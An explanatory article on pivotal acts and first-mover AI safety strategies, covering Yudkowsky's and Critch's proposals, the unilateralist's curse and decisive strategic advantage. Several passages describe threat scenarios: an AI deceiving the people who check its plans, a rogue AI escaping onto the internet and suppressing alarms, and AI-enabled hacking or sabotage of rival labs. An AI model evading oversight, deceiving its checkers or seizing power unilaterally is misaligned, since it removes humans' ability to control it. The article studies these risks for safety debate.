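# Pivotal acts and first-mover safety strategies in advanced AI development

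## The problem: why building one safe system may not be enough

A first-mover safety strategy is a plan to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by having a careful developer build it before careless ones do. The most drastic plans add a pivotal act, which is a single action that ends or greatly reduces the danger from all other AI projects. Usually, one developer would carry it out using its AI. Supporters of these plans think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Many people who share that fear reject the plans because competing to be first intensifies the race. They want restraint, treaties or a slower pace instead.

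### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is far from AGI. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes one way to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers automate AI research, the automated researchers build better AI, and that AI builds even better AI. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

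Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and the goal a system learns can differ from the one they intended without anybody noticing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure was harmless, but a superintelligence with the same kind of fault might be able to keep people from correcting it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch the fault in time. Others take the possibility of human extinction seriously.

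### The first-mover argument

The reasoning behind first-mover strategies runs in four steps:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.
2. Several groups will soon be able to build it.
3. A safe system in one laboratory does not stop another group from building an unsafe one.
4. So a careful group should arrive first, or stop the others, or get everyone to hold back.

A developer that builds the first safe system and merely sells it does nothing to stop other laboratories from building unsafe ones. *Pivotal act*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment, compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. The dealing continues until someone draws a red ace, which is a good outcome, a black ace, which is a catastrophe, or some other card that ends the game. A safe but limited AI is an ordinary card, and the next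 card could be a black ace. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore argues that someone has to use a powerful AI to stop the dealing.

Most of the evidence that several groups will be able to build advanced AI concerns how closely followers trail leaders. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run or modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability in question, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). This gap does not prove that followers could take the final steps alone, since matching last year's best system is easier than building next year's, but it suggests that they would not need long.

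Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rival developers may not hold back from deploying a superintelligence, even though a misaligned one would ruin them along with everyone else. In Tan's model, two developers each decide whether to deploy now or wait. If either developer's system fails, both are ruined, so the loss cancels when a developer compares deploying with waiting. That leaves only the prize, which goes to whoever moves first. A bigger catastrophe therefore does not delay deployment in the model, and it even widens the range of conditions under which both developers rationally deploy at an expected loss.

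Tan's result depends heavily on the assumptions that the second mover gets almost nothing and that the rival is already accelerating, so waiting does not make ruin less likely. If one side's restraint would lead the other to wait as well, the risk of ruin no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the choice before a race has begun, in which mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Legal liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and an agreement to share the prize makes coming second less bad.

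The camps in this debate disagree at different steps. People who expect AI to stay controllable deny the danger in step 1 and think ordinary care is enough. On step 2, some think one project may get so far ahead that no rival catches up in time to matter. Supporters of a treaty accept that several groups are on course to build advanced AI, but think governments could stop them, for instance by controlling the specialised chips that training requires.

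Some people also dispute step 3 and favour "defensive acceleration", which Barnett and Scher trace to a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They would invest heavily in defensive technology, so that society can withstand dangerous AI in other people's hands and nobody has to prevent every unsafe project. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach because some technologies, especially biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

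People who accept the first three steps of the argument still disagree about the fourth. The founders of some AI companies chose to compete for first place. Their critics reply that each new competitor is another group that might build an unsafe system, and leaves everyone less time for safety work. In some mathematical models of a race, adding a competitor raises the risk. Sceptics of restraint answer that a promise to hold back restrains only the developers who keep it.

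### Lead and decisive strategic advantage

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. How large a capability advantage those months give depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose AI capability, on some scale, doubles every two years. A developer six months ahead then has a system about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its system 64 times as capable.

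The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace explains the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, which is rarely enough to dominate anyone. But if AI advances to superintelligence very quickly and at an accelerating rate, a project that starts slightly late may still be far inferior when the leader finishes. The leader could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Among other things, a singleton could prevent every unsafe project, which would solve the problem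 in step 3, but it would also have more power than any company or government has ever held.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the same guide. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, because their owners gain more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown since he wrote that in 2014. Casper and Mindermann expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, and a project with a hundred times the money would need roughly a hundredth of the productivity jump. Christiano's argument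 that technologies spread has held up better, judging by how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones. A lead of 3 to 12 months looks far too small for world domination at ordinary rates of progress, though that could change if AI speeds up AI research sharply enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that several developers could each carry out the same drastic act, and that all of them are unbiased and want only what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the act will still happen too often. Each developer estimates the act's value, and some estimates come out too high. One overestimate is enough for someone to act, so the most optimistic developer in effect makes the decision.

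In their model, each of *N* agents forms an estimate equal to the act's true value *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the act would do real harm (*V* = −1) and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

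The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, which matters for treaties. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic party decides whether it goes ahead, and one mistaken refusal can block a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity," under which agents in such a position should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their information, discount their own estimates, or leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution. The paper also considers the objection that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to them. It responds that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones,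 and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

Another reply is that sensible agents would anticipate the problem. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that an agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, presumably because all the others judged the act harmful. With five agents, each right three times in four, a lone optimist who knew that the other four had judged against the act should put the chance that it is good at 1 in 28. But if everyone reasons like this and refrains from acting whatever they believe, their inaction no longer reveals their judgement. Agents should then randomise. With fifteen such agents, one who favours the act should carry it out about 15% of the time. It is hard to imagine a laboratory making such a consequential decision at random, and the essay finds that a majority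 vote makes mistakes far less often.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants generally acted alone too often, as the theory of the unilateralist's curse predicts. They were more restrained when only a few people could act and those few knew that the stakes were high, because nobody wanted sole responsibility for a disaster. A handful of AI companies facing a world-changing decision look more like this exception than the general rule, though survey scenarios are weak evidence of how people would act in a real case. The simple model also leaves out two facts about developers. They read much of the same evidence, so their errors are not independent, which weakens the curse. They also stand to gain from going ahead, which strengthens it.

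### From acting alone to acting together

The proposals differ most in how many others have to agree. This table runs from the most to the least unilateral.

| Strategy | What it involves | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone by force | One developer uses its AI to stop all dangerous rivals | Nobody's |
| Lead and set norms | A careful company stays at the front and pulls rivals and lawmakers towards safer practice | Nobody's at first; rivals must later follow |
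| Win as a nation | One government backs a project to reach superintelligence first and control what others build | The country's own developers, and perhaps its allies |
| Deter by threat | States threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance | No agreement, but rivals must believe the threat |
| Slow down together | Leading developers keep building, at a slower pace | Leading developers and, before long, rival states |
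| Halt by treaty | Governments stop frontier development until they have good reason to think it safe | Nearly every state able to build advanced AI |

A strategy that needs less cooperation is easier to start, but that does not make it safer. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for an American national project and for a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and as low for a halt to development. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high for a national project and for today's lightly regulated competition. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit. They concede that a halt would be difficult to bring about, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, since it leaves open how development should eventually resume.

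As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Casper and Mindermann say developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. The leading companies publicly favour a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed one within nine hours on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that democracies can slow down only as far as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows.

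## The pivotal act: using one AI to stop all dangerous others

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the idea of a pivotal act for a world in which rival developers will not coordinate to hold back, or cannot do so for long. Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Its opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same span. Nobody can check a prediction about the next billion years, but the definition usefully excludes most good deeds, even very large ones, because they would leave humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI about where it was.

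Until late 2021, alignment researchers used "pivotal" for disasters as well as successes. This made it awkward to ask what the easiest pivotal event would be, since destroying the world is probably easier than saving it. They now reserve the word for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a win or by making one much more likely. A pivotal act therefore doesn't have to solve the alignment problem.

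### What counts and what does not

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people should resist stretching it to cover acts that don't make a large difference by themselves. Suppose a donor who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant would rather write about unemployed truck drivers than about controlling something smarter than people, because the paper on truck drivers is sure to get finished. The applicant can easily invent a link to extinction: unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. All of this may be true, but truck drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on international relations, so protecting them would hardly change the odds of extinction.

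In the card-deck comparison, a joker that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace would change the whole game, for better or worse. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would also be pivotal, even though the dealing continued. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be pivotal, though Arbital calls the increase to 51% highly desirable.

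One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that emulates fifty human researchers at 10,000 times the speed of a living brain, so that each does 27 years of thinking in a day. The world would not yet be safe, because the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. But they would have centuries for work that everyone else has to rush, which improves the odds enough to count as pivotal. Raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people were clearly smarter than anyone alive today would also count, as would preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising.

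Arbital does not count curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as pivotal acts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Developers continued to compete after its release. Arbital treats a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

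### The argument for one large act

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of his argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He starts by arguing that there is a time limit, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If all the large developers held back, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

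Yudkowsky had roughly estimated the length of this period in September 2021, during an online debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. In the published transcript, he says that in the best case only a few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. During that time they could still choose not to scale it up to a lethal level, but afterwards too many others would have it.

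A weak AI that does nothing dangerous is no help. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also safe, but building one would not prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later. So the few leading developers have to use their AI for something large enough to stop anyone else from doing so. An AI that can do that can probably also kill everyone, so its builders must first ensure that it won't. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its operators actively keep it safe.

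They also have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failure, and developers can learn from the failures of weak systems. But once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, a serious mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI systems usually become reliable through millions of attempts at a task where failure does little harm, and developers cannot rehearse a world-changing act this way. The AI must therefore carry its good behaviour over from safe training tasks to a dangerous task it has never done. The agent that kept walking to the coin's old position failed to do this in a much simpler setting.

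The remaining hope is a pivotal weak act, which an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Yudkowsky says that people have looked for one without success, and that there is no reason why one should exist. If humans could perform the act unaided, they could do it now. Otherwise, the AI has to work out things that no human could, and that ability makes it dangerous.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept an AI that performed some pivotal feat of engineering if its chance of killing more than a billion people were less than 50%. He argues that current methods do not come close to meeting even this standard.

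### What "melt all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn" or "melt" all GPUs, the chips developers use to train most AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power a real pivotal act would need and how far outside acceptable politics it would lie, but he does not recommend it. In 2022 he called it a mild overestimate of the power required. In a discussion with Ngo, he said that aligning an AI to do this would be needlessly hard, because the AI would have to get far too many details right in the open world.

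Yudkowsky also uses this example to test alignment proposals, asking whether a method could align an AI able to shut down all the world's GPUs. Many proposals turn out to apply only to systems too weak to do this, or to depend on a powerful system already being safe.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had another act in mind, one that would be easier to align an AI to perform but just as unacceptable politically. He did not describe it, so critics can argue about the GPU example but cannot check whether the act he prefers would work or how dangerous an AI it would need.

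### Building an AI for one task

If one act is enough, developers do not need an AI that understands and pursues everything people value, which Yudkowsky considers far out of reach for a first attempt. They could instead build a limited task AGI (Arbital's term), which does a single large job and little else. It is hard to find a job that is large enough to be pivotal but narrow enough to make the AI much safer to build. Google Maps, for example, is safe and narrow but cannot be used to carry out a pivotal act.

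In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would do superhuman engineering without also writing AI code or modelling human psychology in detail, two abilities he considered even more dangerous. He guessed that the first alignment method to work in practice would be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need, and 2% getting it to think about one dangerous topic without choosing a plan that kills people. Developers could also limit how much information the AI considers at once, raising the limit slowly and only as far as the task requires. He did not think these precautions would make the project safe, even in combination.

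Yudkowsky mainly doubted that an AI's abilities could be separated so neatly. An AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want it to. Ngo thought training could separate abilities more than this example suggests. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, whereas developers can train an AI on mathematics or on experiments that last a few hours. Such an AI might reason very well but become incoherent over a week or a month, as the language model GPT-3 did over much shorter stretches. Yudkowsky answered that these limits can fail to hold. He recalled a model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) but could handle about 4,000.

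Commercial developers have not kept to these limits. They use AI for AI research, including the coding that Yudkowsky wanted a limited AI to avoid. To build a task AI, a developer would have to be willing to leave out profitable abilities that its rivals include.

### The search for a pivotal weak act

Several of the ideas that came up when Ngo and Yudkowsky debated were candidates for a milder act. Yudkowsky had an answer to each.

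| Candidate | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Have AI do alignment research faster than people can | This needs AI that writes AI code and models people in detail, so it is more dangerous than other pivotal acts |
| Monitor all AGI projects, so that the US and China can work together without fearing a secret race | Countries do not behave like this, and any version they accepted would fail once the know-how spread |
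| Produce evidence of the danger that persuades world leaders to restrict progress | This amounts to superhuman manipulation, about the worst ability to try to align |
| Analyse scientific data that the AI had no part in collecting | This is safer, but no known pivotal act needs only this |
| Prove mathematical theorems | If a proof could save the world, this would at once become the best line of research |

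The reply about monitoring depends more on a view of how governments behave than on claims about AI, and Ngo did not pursue it, because neither man was an expert on geopolitics. MIRI itself has since turned to international treaties. The reply about evidence seems too quick. Superhuman persuasion is dangerous, but leaders could also be persuaded by a demonstration they can check for themselves, such as a test in which an AI deceives its developers, though they might still not act sensibly.

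Developments since the debate have partly tested the two men's views on theorem-proving. Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than people at mathematics without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this possible for a narrow system, but warned that the skills behind good mathematics are closer to other skills than they look. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model. This supports both Yudkowsky's suspicion that mathematical ability comes with many other abilities and Ngo's view that AI can make dramatic progress in mathematics without catastrophe. It is not an example of a weak pivotal act, because proving a theorem does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

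Yudkowsky rejects checking an AI's plan before carrying it out as another way round the problem. He argues that a pivotal plan would rely on facts that people do not know, so they could not work out all its effects. Christiano disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky's list, arguing that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. But the evidence from those fields comes mostly from work by people who wanted their designs to succeed, so it is a weaker guide to checking a plan from an AI that is trying to fool its checkers.

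Christiano also doubts that an AI would have to go straight from safe training tasks to one enormous, dangerous task. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects alongside many humans. A commenter on his post reads Yudkowsky as answering that an AI trained only on small tasks either remains too weak for the large one, or acquires general intelligence and becomes dangerous as soon as somebody gives it the large task. The two sides disagree about general intelligence, which Christiano thinks grows gradually and can be studied as it grows.

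Yudkowsky also neglects speed and cost when he argues that useful acts must be beyond human ability. The emulated researchers in Arbital's example think faster than living ones but no better, and their speed is enough to make the act pivotal. Christiano likewise expects AI to transform the world through high speed and low cost well before it understands much that humans do not. An AI with the judgement of a good human researcher might therefore achieve something pivotal if it were fast and cheap enough. It would still have to be trustworthy, and an emulated human has an advantage there because it starts with human values.

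### One large lead, or gradual progress

Christiano thinks the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided. He argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI might do, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive. He says that looking for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do.

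*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, by a writer closer to Yudkowsky's side, traces much of this dispute to the speed of AI progress. According to the review, Christiano expects small advances, with several companies adopting each one before the next arrives. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, with most of the gains going to the leader. If Christiano is right, AI that can double the pace of AI research will also greatly speed up alignment research, and no developer will be far enough ahead to stop the others by force. The review replies that alignment research may benefit less, because it may be easier to specify exactly what counts as success in building more capable AI, and so to produce data for training AI to do it.

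The review also explains how gradual progress could suddenly accelerate. In a model that Christiano has used, capability *x* grows according to d*x*/d*t* = *x*², so better AI improves AI faster, and growth becomes infinite at a finite date. The review combines two such curves, one for AI that assists research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, which starts at a lower level but eventually overtakes the first. The growth rate jumps at the crossover, though capability itself does not. If growth follows d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the time left before it becomes infinite is 1/(*kx*), so if *k* is ten times larger for self-improving AI, ten remaining years shrink to one at the crossover. Smooth progress so far is therefore only weak evidence that progress will stay smooth.

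Even a large lead matters less if defence is easy. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on why a pre-emptive pivotal act might be necessary, assumes that attack is easier than defence and that an advantage in intelligence counts for more than an advantage in material resources. The author concedes that the argument does not hold as it stands if these assumptions fail and the strongest AI is never far ahead of the next strongest, but thinks the assumptions are probably true.

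Buterin challenges the assumption about defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which the leading AI advances extremely fast and everyone else makes no progress, but it assumes that the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side and that its owners start building defences in time.

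So far, progress has looked more like Christiano's picture. Open-weight models trail the leaders by months, and AI contributes to research long before it can perform anything like a pivotal act. But gradual progress does not remove the original problem. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that if nobody performs a pivotal act, there will be a growing number of AGIs that can improve themselves, each obeying its own owner. Every owner would then have to stay careful indefinitely.

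Christiano also objects that a company strong enough to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could impose any other rule it liked. Governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how effectively they would respond. He considers ordinary policy work a better bet. Its success would be historically unusual, but he thinks the odds are much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances. Yudkowsky's low estimate is partly a judgement about politics, so people can accept much of his case about AI and still agree with Christiano on this point. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has developed an alternative, also objects to how planning a pivotal act affects a company and its rivals.

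### How much time an act would buy

Some people use "pivotal act" for anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years or decades. Under the stricter definition, a delay counts only if somebody can turn it into a lasting solution. A six-year delay is enough if there is a plan that takes six years. If nobody knows how long alignment will take, the delay has to last as long as necessary, which requires much more power.

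A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining permanent control of the world or preventing any AI from gaining such control in the foreseeable future. Prevention may be much easier and is less alarming to everyone else, though an AI able to do it worldwide would still give its owners extraordinary power.

Thomas Cederborg argues that even shutting down every rival might not provide much extra time. In one of his scenarios, an AI permanently stops all competing projects and guarantees that the next AI, which will shape the whole future, will pursue exactly the goal people give it. People still have to choose that goal quickly, under pressures that do not come from rivals. One proposal adds up everyone's preferences, rescaled so that each person's vary by the same amount. It looks fair, and nobody notices its flaw.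 The resulting AI makes life very pleasant and gently leads people to accept a shrinking population, until humanity dies out after a few dozen generations. Cederborg concludes that researchers should study now what goals to give such an AI, instead of counting on a long pause later.

One reader objected that, by definition, an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. But Arbital's emulated researchers count as pivotal even though they might fail, so the definition does not guarantee enough time. Cederborg's scenario is contrived, and its importance depends on how strong the internal pressure would be, but Cederborg is right on the basic point that removing competitors does not settle what the winner should build.

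In a comment on the critical review, Yudkowsky writes that humanity should use the extra time to "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". Smarter people could then decide how to solve the alignment problem. He does not think experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough for humanity as it is now.

### Whether the term misleads

Ngo complained during the debate that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, would like people to stop using the term. He thinks it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to invent heroic plans. Complex systems seldom become safe through heroism. A nuclear power station is safe mainly because engineers add many layers of protection and stop faults from spreading. Brave firefighters might save a station in an emergency, but nobody would design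 one to depend on them. Kulveit also expects ordinary incentives to help somewhat, since developers may want better alignment methods in order to make better products, though he does not claim that this will be sufficient.

A defender of the term replied that such general rules don't show when a situation is an exception. Advanced AI is new, and its dangers depend on how it works, regardless of what has been true of other complex systems. Another defender argued that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them, and that asking for a pivotal act forces a planner to explain how the danger would end.

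Kulveit agrees that planners should answer that question, but he disputes the assumption that small improvements do not add up. Arbital's card that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, but forty such improvements would raise it to 90% if their effects added together. They would add up to much less if a single reckless project could still undo them all. Whether one could depends on whether defences can contain one dangerous AI, and so on the balance between attack and defence.

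The critical review proposes the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act". The new term keeps Yudkowsky's demand for an aligned AI capable enough to protect the world from unaligned ones, but leaves open how it would do so. Such a system could have many owners and would not have to begin with one developer acting alone.

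## The pivotal process: Critch's objections and alternative

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity must change course to survive advanced AI, but he does not want a single developer to make that change for everyone. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argued that an AI company does harm merely by planning to shut down its rivals by force, and that the usual argument for such plans is fallacious. Two months later, his *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) described how many institutions might reach the same result together. Several well-known writers on AI risk replied, most of them critically.

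### Harm before anyone acts

Critch's first post covers fewer plans than Arbital's definition. He objects to shutting down all other AGI projects "forcibly", which means violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. For example, a company's AI might hack into rivals' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without hurting anyone, or flood the media with generated campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means. The company could also demonstrate one of these powers and tell its rivals to shut down "or else". Emulating fifty researchers so that they can think quickly about alignment involves no such force, so the objection largely doesn't apply to it.

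A company with a forcible plan needs staff who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch predicts that this attitude will cause trouble long before the company has an AGI. Its people distrust other institutions, which then stop wanting to work with them. Inside the company, the "us against the world" attitude gets harder to sustain as the team grows and members leave for other institutions, and a new employee with conventional opinions starts to look like a possible defector. If the team eventually controls a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the project down or defend themselves.

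The plan also changes how rivals behave. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies will probably hear of it. They then have a reason to get to AGI first, and may fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could accidentally injure people. Critch expects frightened competitors to take more risks. In the second post, he adds that the company's chief executive has reason to worry that developers who would break into other companies for the greater good might also walk out with the AGI on a thumb drive.

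These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a laboratory that tried. He had heard the argument for force from dozens of people, and at least a dozen stood by it when he pressed them, but he said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to accept it. The predictions about rivals seem stronger than those about staff. The Manhattan Project kept thousands of people working together on a secret weapon during a war, though one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its designs to the Soviet Union.

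### Why force does not follow

Critch sets out the argument he kept hearing in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

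Critch accepts the first two steps, although he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". They show that somebody should stop unsafe projects, but not that the first developer should do so, or that anyone should use an AGI to do it. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. The company can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology. The company would still contribute advice and infrastructure, but would not have to make every judgement alone.

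This is logically right, but many defenders of pivotal acts also assume that outsiders will not act in time. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter pointed out that these defenders are just much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, not committing a fallacy.

Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He calls this Idea A, for "alright". Idea B, for "bad", is that AGI companies should plan to build this capability themselves. Weapons that disable only electronics would do much less damage than bombs, which he thinks is why well-meaning people are also drawn to Idea B. But if a company uses its AGI to design or carry out the attack, the company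 has to trust a system that may be deceiving it.

Idea A is less cooperative than it sounds. Destroying a country's data centres is an attack on that country, whoever does it, and a government that expected such an attack might race as desperately as a threatened company would. Idea A's advantage is that a government or an alliance would answer to more people than a company does.

Yudkowsky replied that Idea A "sounds obviously impossible in real life". He said that if Critch managed it, he would congratulate Critch and change how he himself talked about pivotal acts. He suggested that Critch first try the easier task of getting the world to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

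### Reaching the outcome in parts

In his second post, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, which is a change that puts humanity on a safer path, from the way it comes about. One person, company or AI system can cause it through a pivotal act, or many institutions can each contribute a part through a pivotal distributed process ("pivotal process" for short).

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of emitters can also shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents by releasing a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics. A single institution that imposed this system on the world would be carrying out a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies might design the emitters, others might build them, and states would install them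 in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would be enough to make the world safe, because he is interested in how it comes about.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act, but he sees this as a reason not to let one actor try. He considers a pivotal process safer because it does not change the whole world at once. He also considers it easier, although it takes more coordination, because nobody has to alarm every other institution or staff a laboratory with people who think like "villains". He does not predict that humanity will succeed, but he thinks a process is a better bet than a single act.

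The word "villains" comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had advised people to think of themselves as villains because would-be heroes often do stupid things. Wentworth gives the example of a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. Regulators might need decades to get it to most people, so he thinks anyone who had it should obviously release it. The example assumes that the virus is harmless, but the person releasing it would have to judge that alone, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust the judgement of whoever is most willing to go ahead.

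In reply to the second post, Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether drones would kill the leaders who resisted. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal could not be judged less frightening until it was less vague. This is a fair criticism of the immune system. States can consent to emitters in their own territory, but if one refuses, the others must either leave a gap in coverage or coerce it.

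Other commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised technical problems. Software that searches the whole internet for rogue AI would be complicated and need constant updates, which would make it hackable. A rogue AI could suppress the alarm until it had shielded its computers from the pulse. One commenter believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would amount to launching a missile, possibly at China or Russia.

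### Comparing the odds

Wentworth objected more generally that Critch had listed problems with aiming for a unilateral act but had never compared its chances of success with those of the alternative. He argued that anyone who prefers the multilateral route must believe either that a unilateral act is so bad that avoiding it justifies a much higher risk of extinction, or that aiming for one does not reduce that risk much more than aiming for a multilateral act. Wentworth assumed that most critics believe the second, but he thought that aiming to act alone makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react.

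Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without the intentions that must precede it. He argued that a project able to carry out an invasive act would cause years of fear and panic in other institutions. Wentworth thought he had already allowed for this. But he gave no calculation to support his factors of ten, and Critch gave no estimate for either route, so their exchange mainly shows where an estimate is needed.

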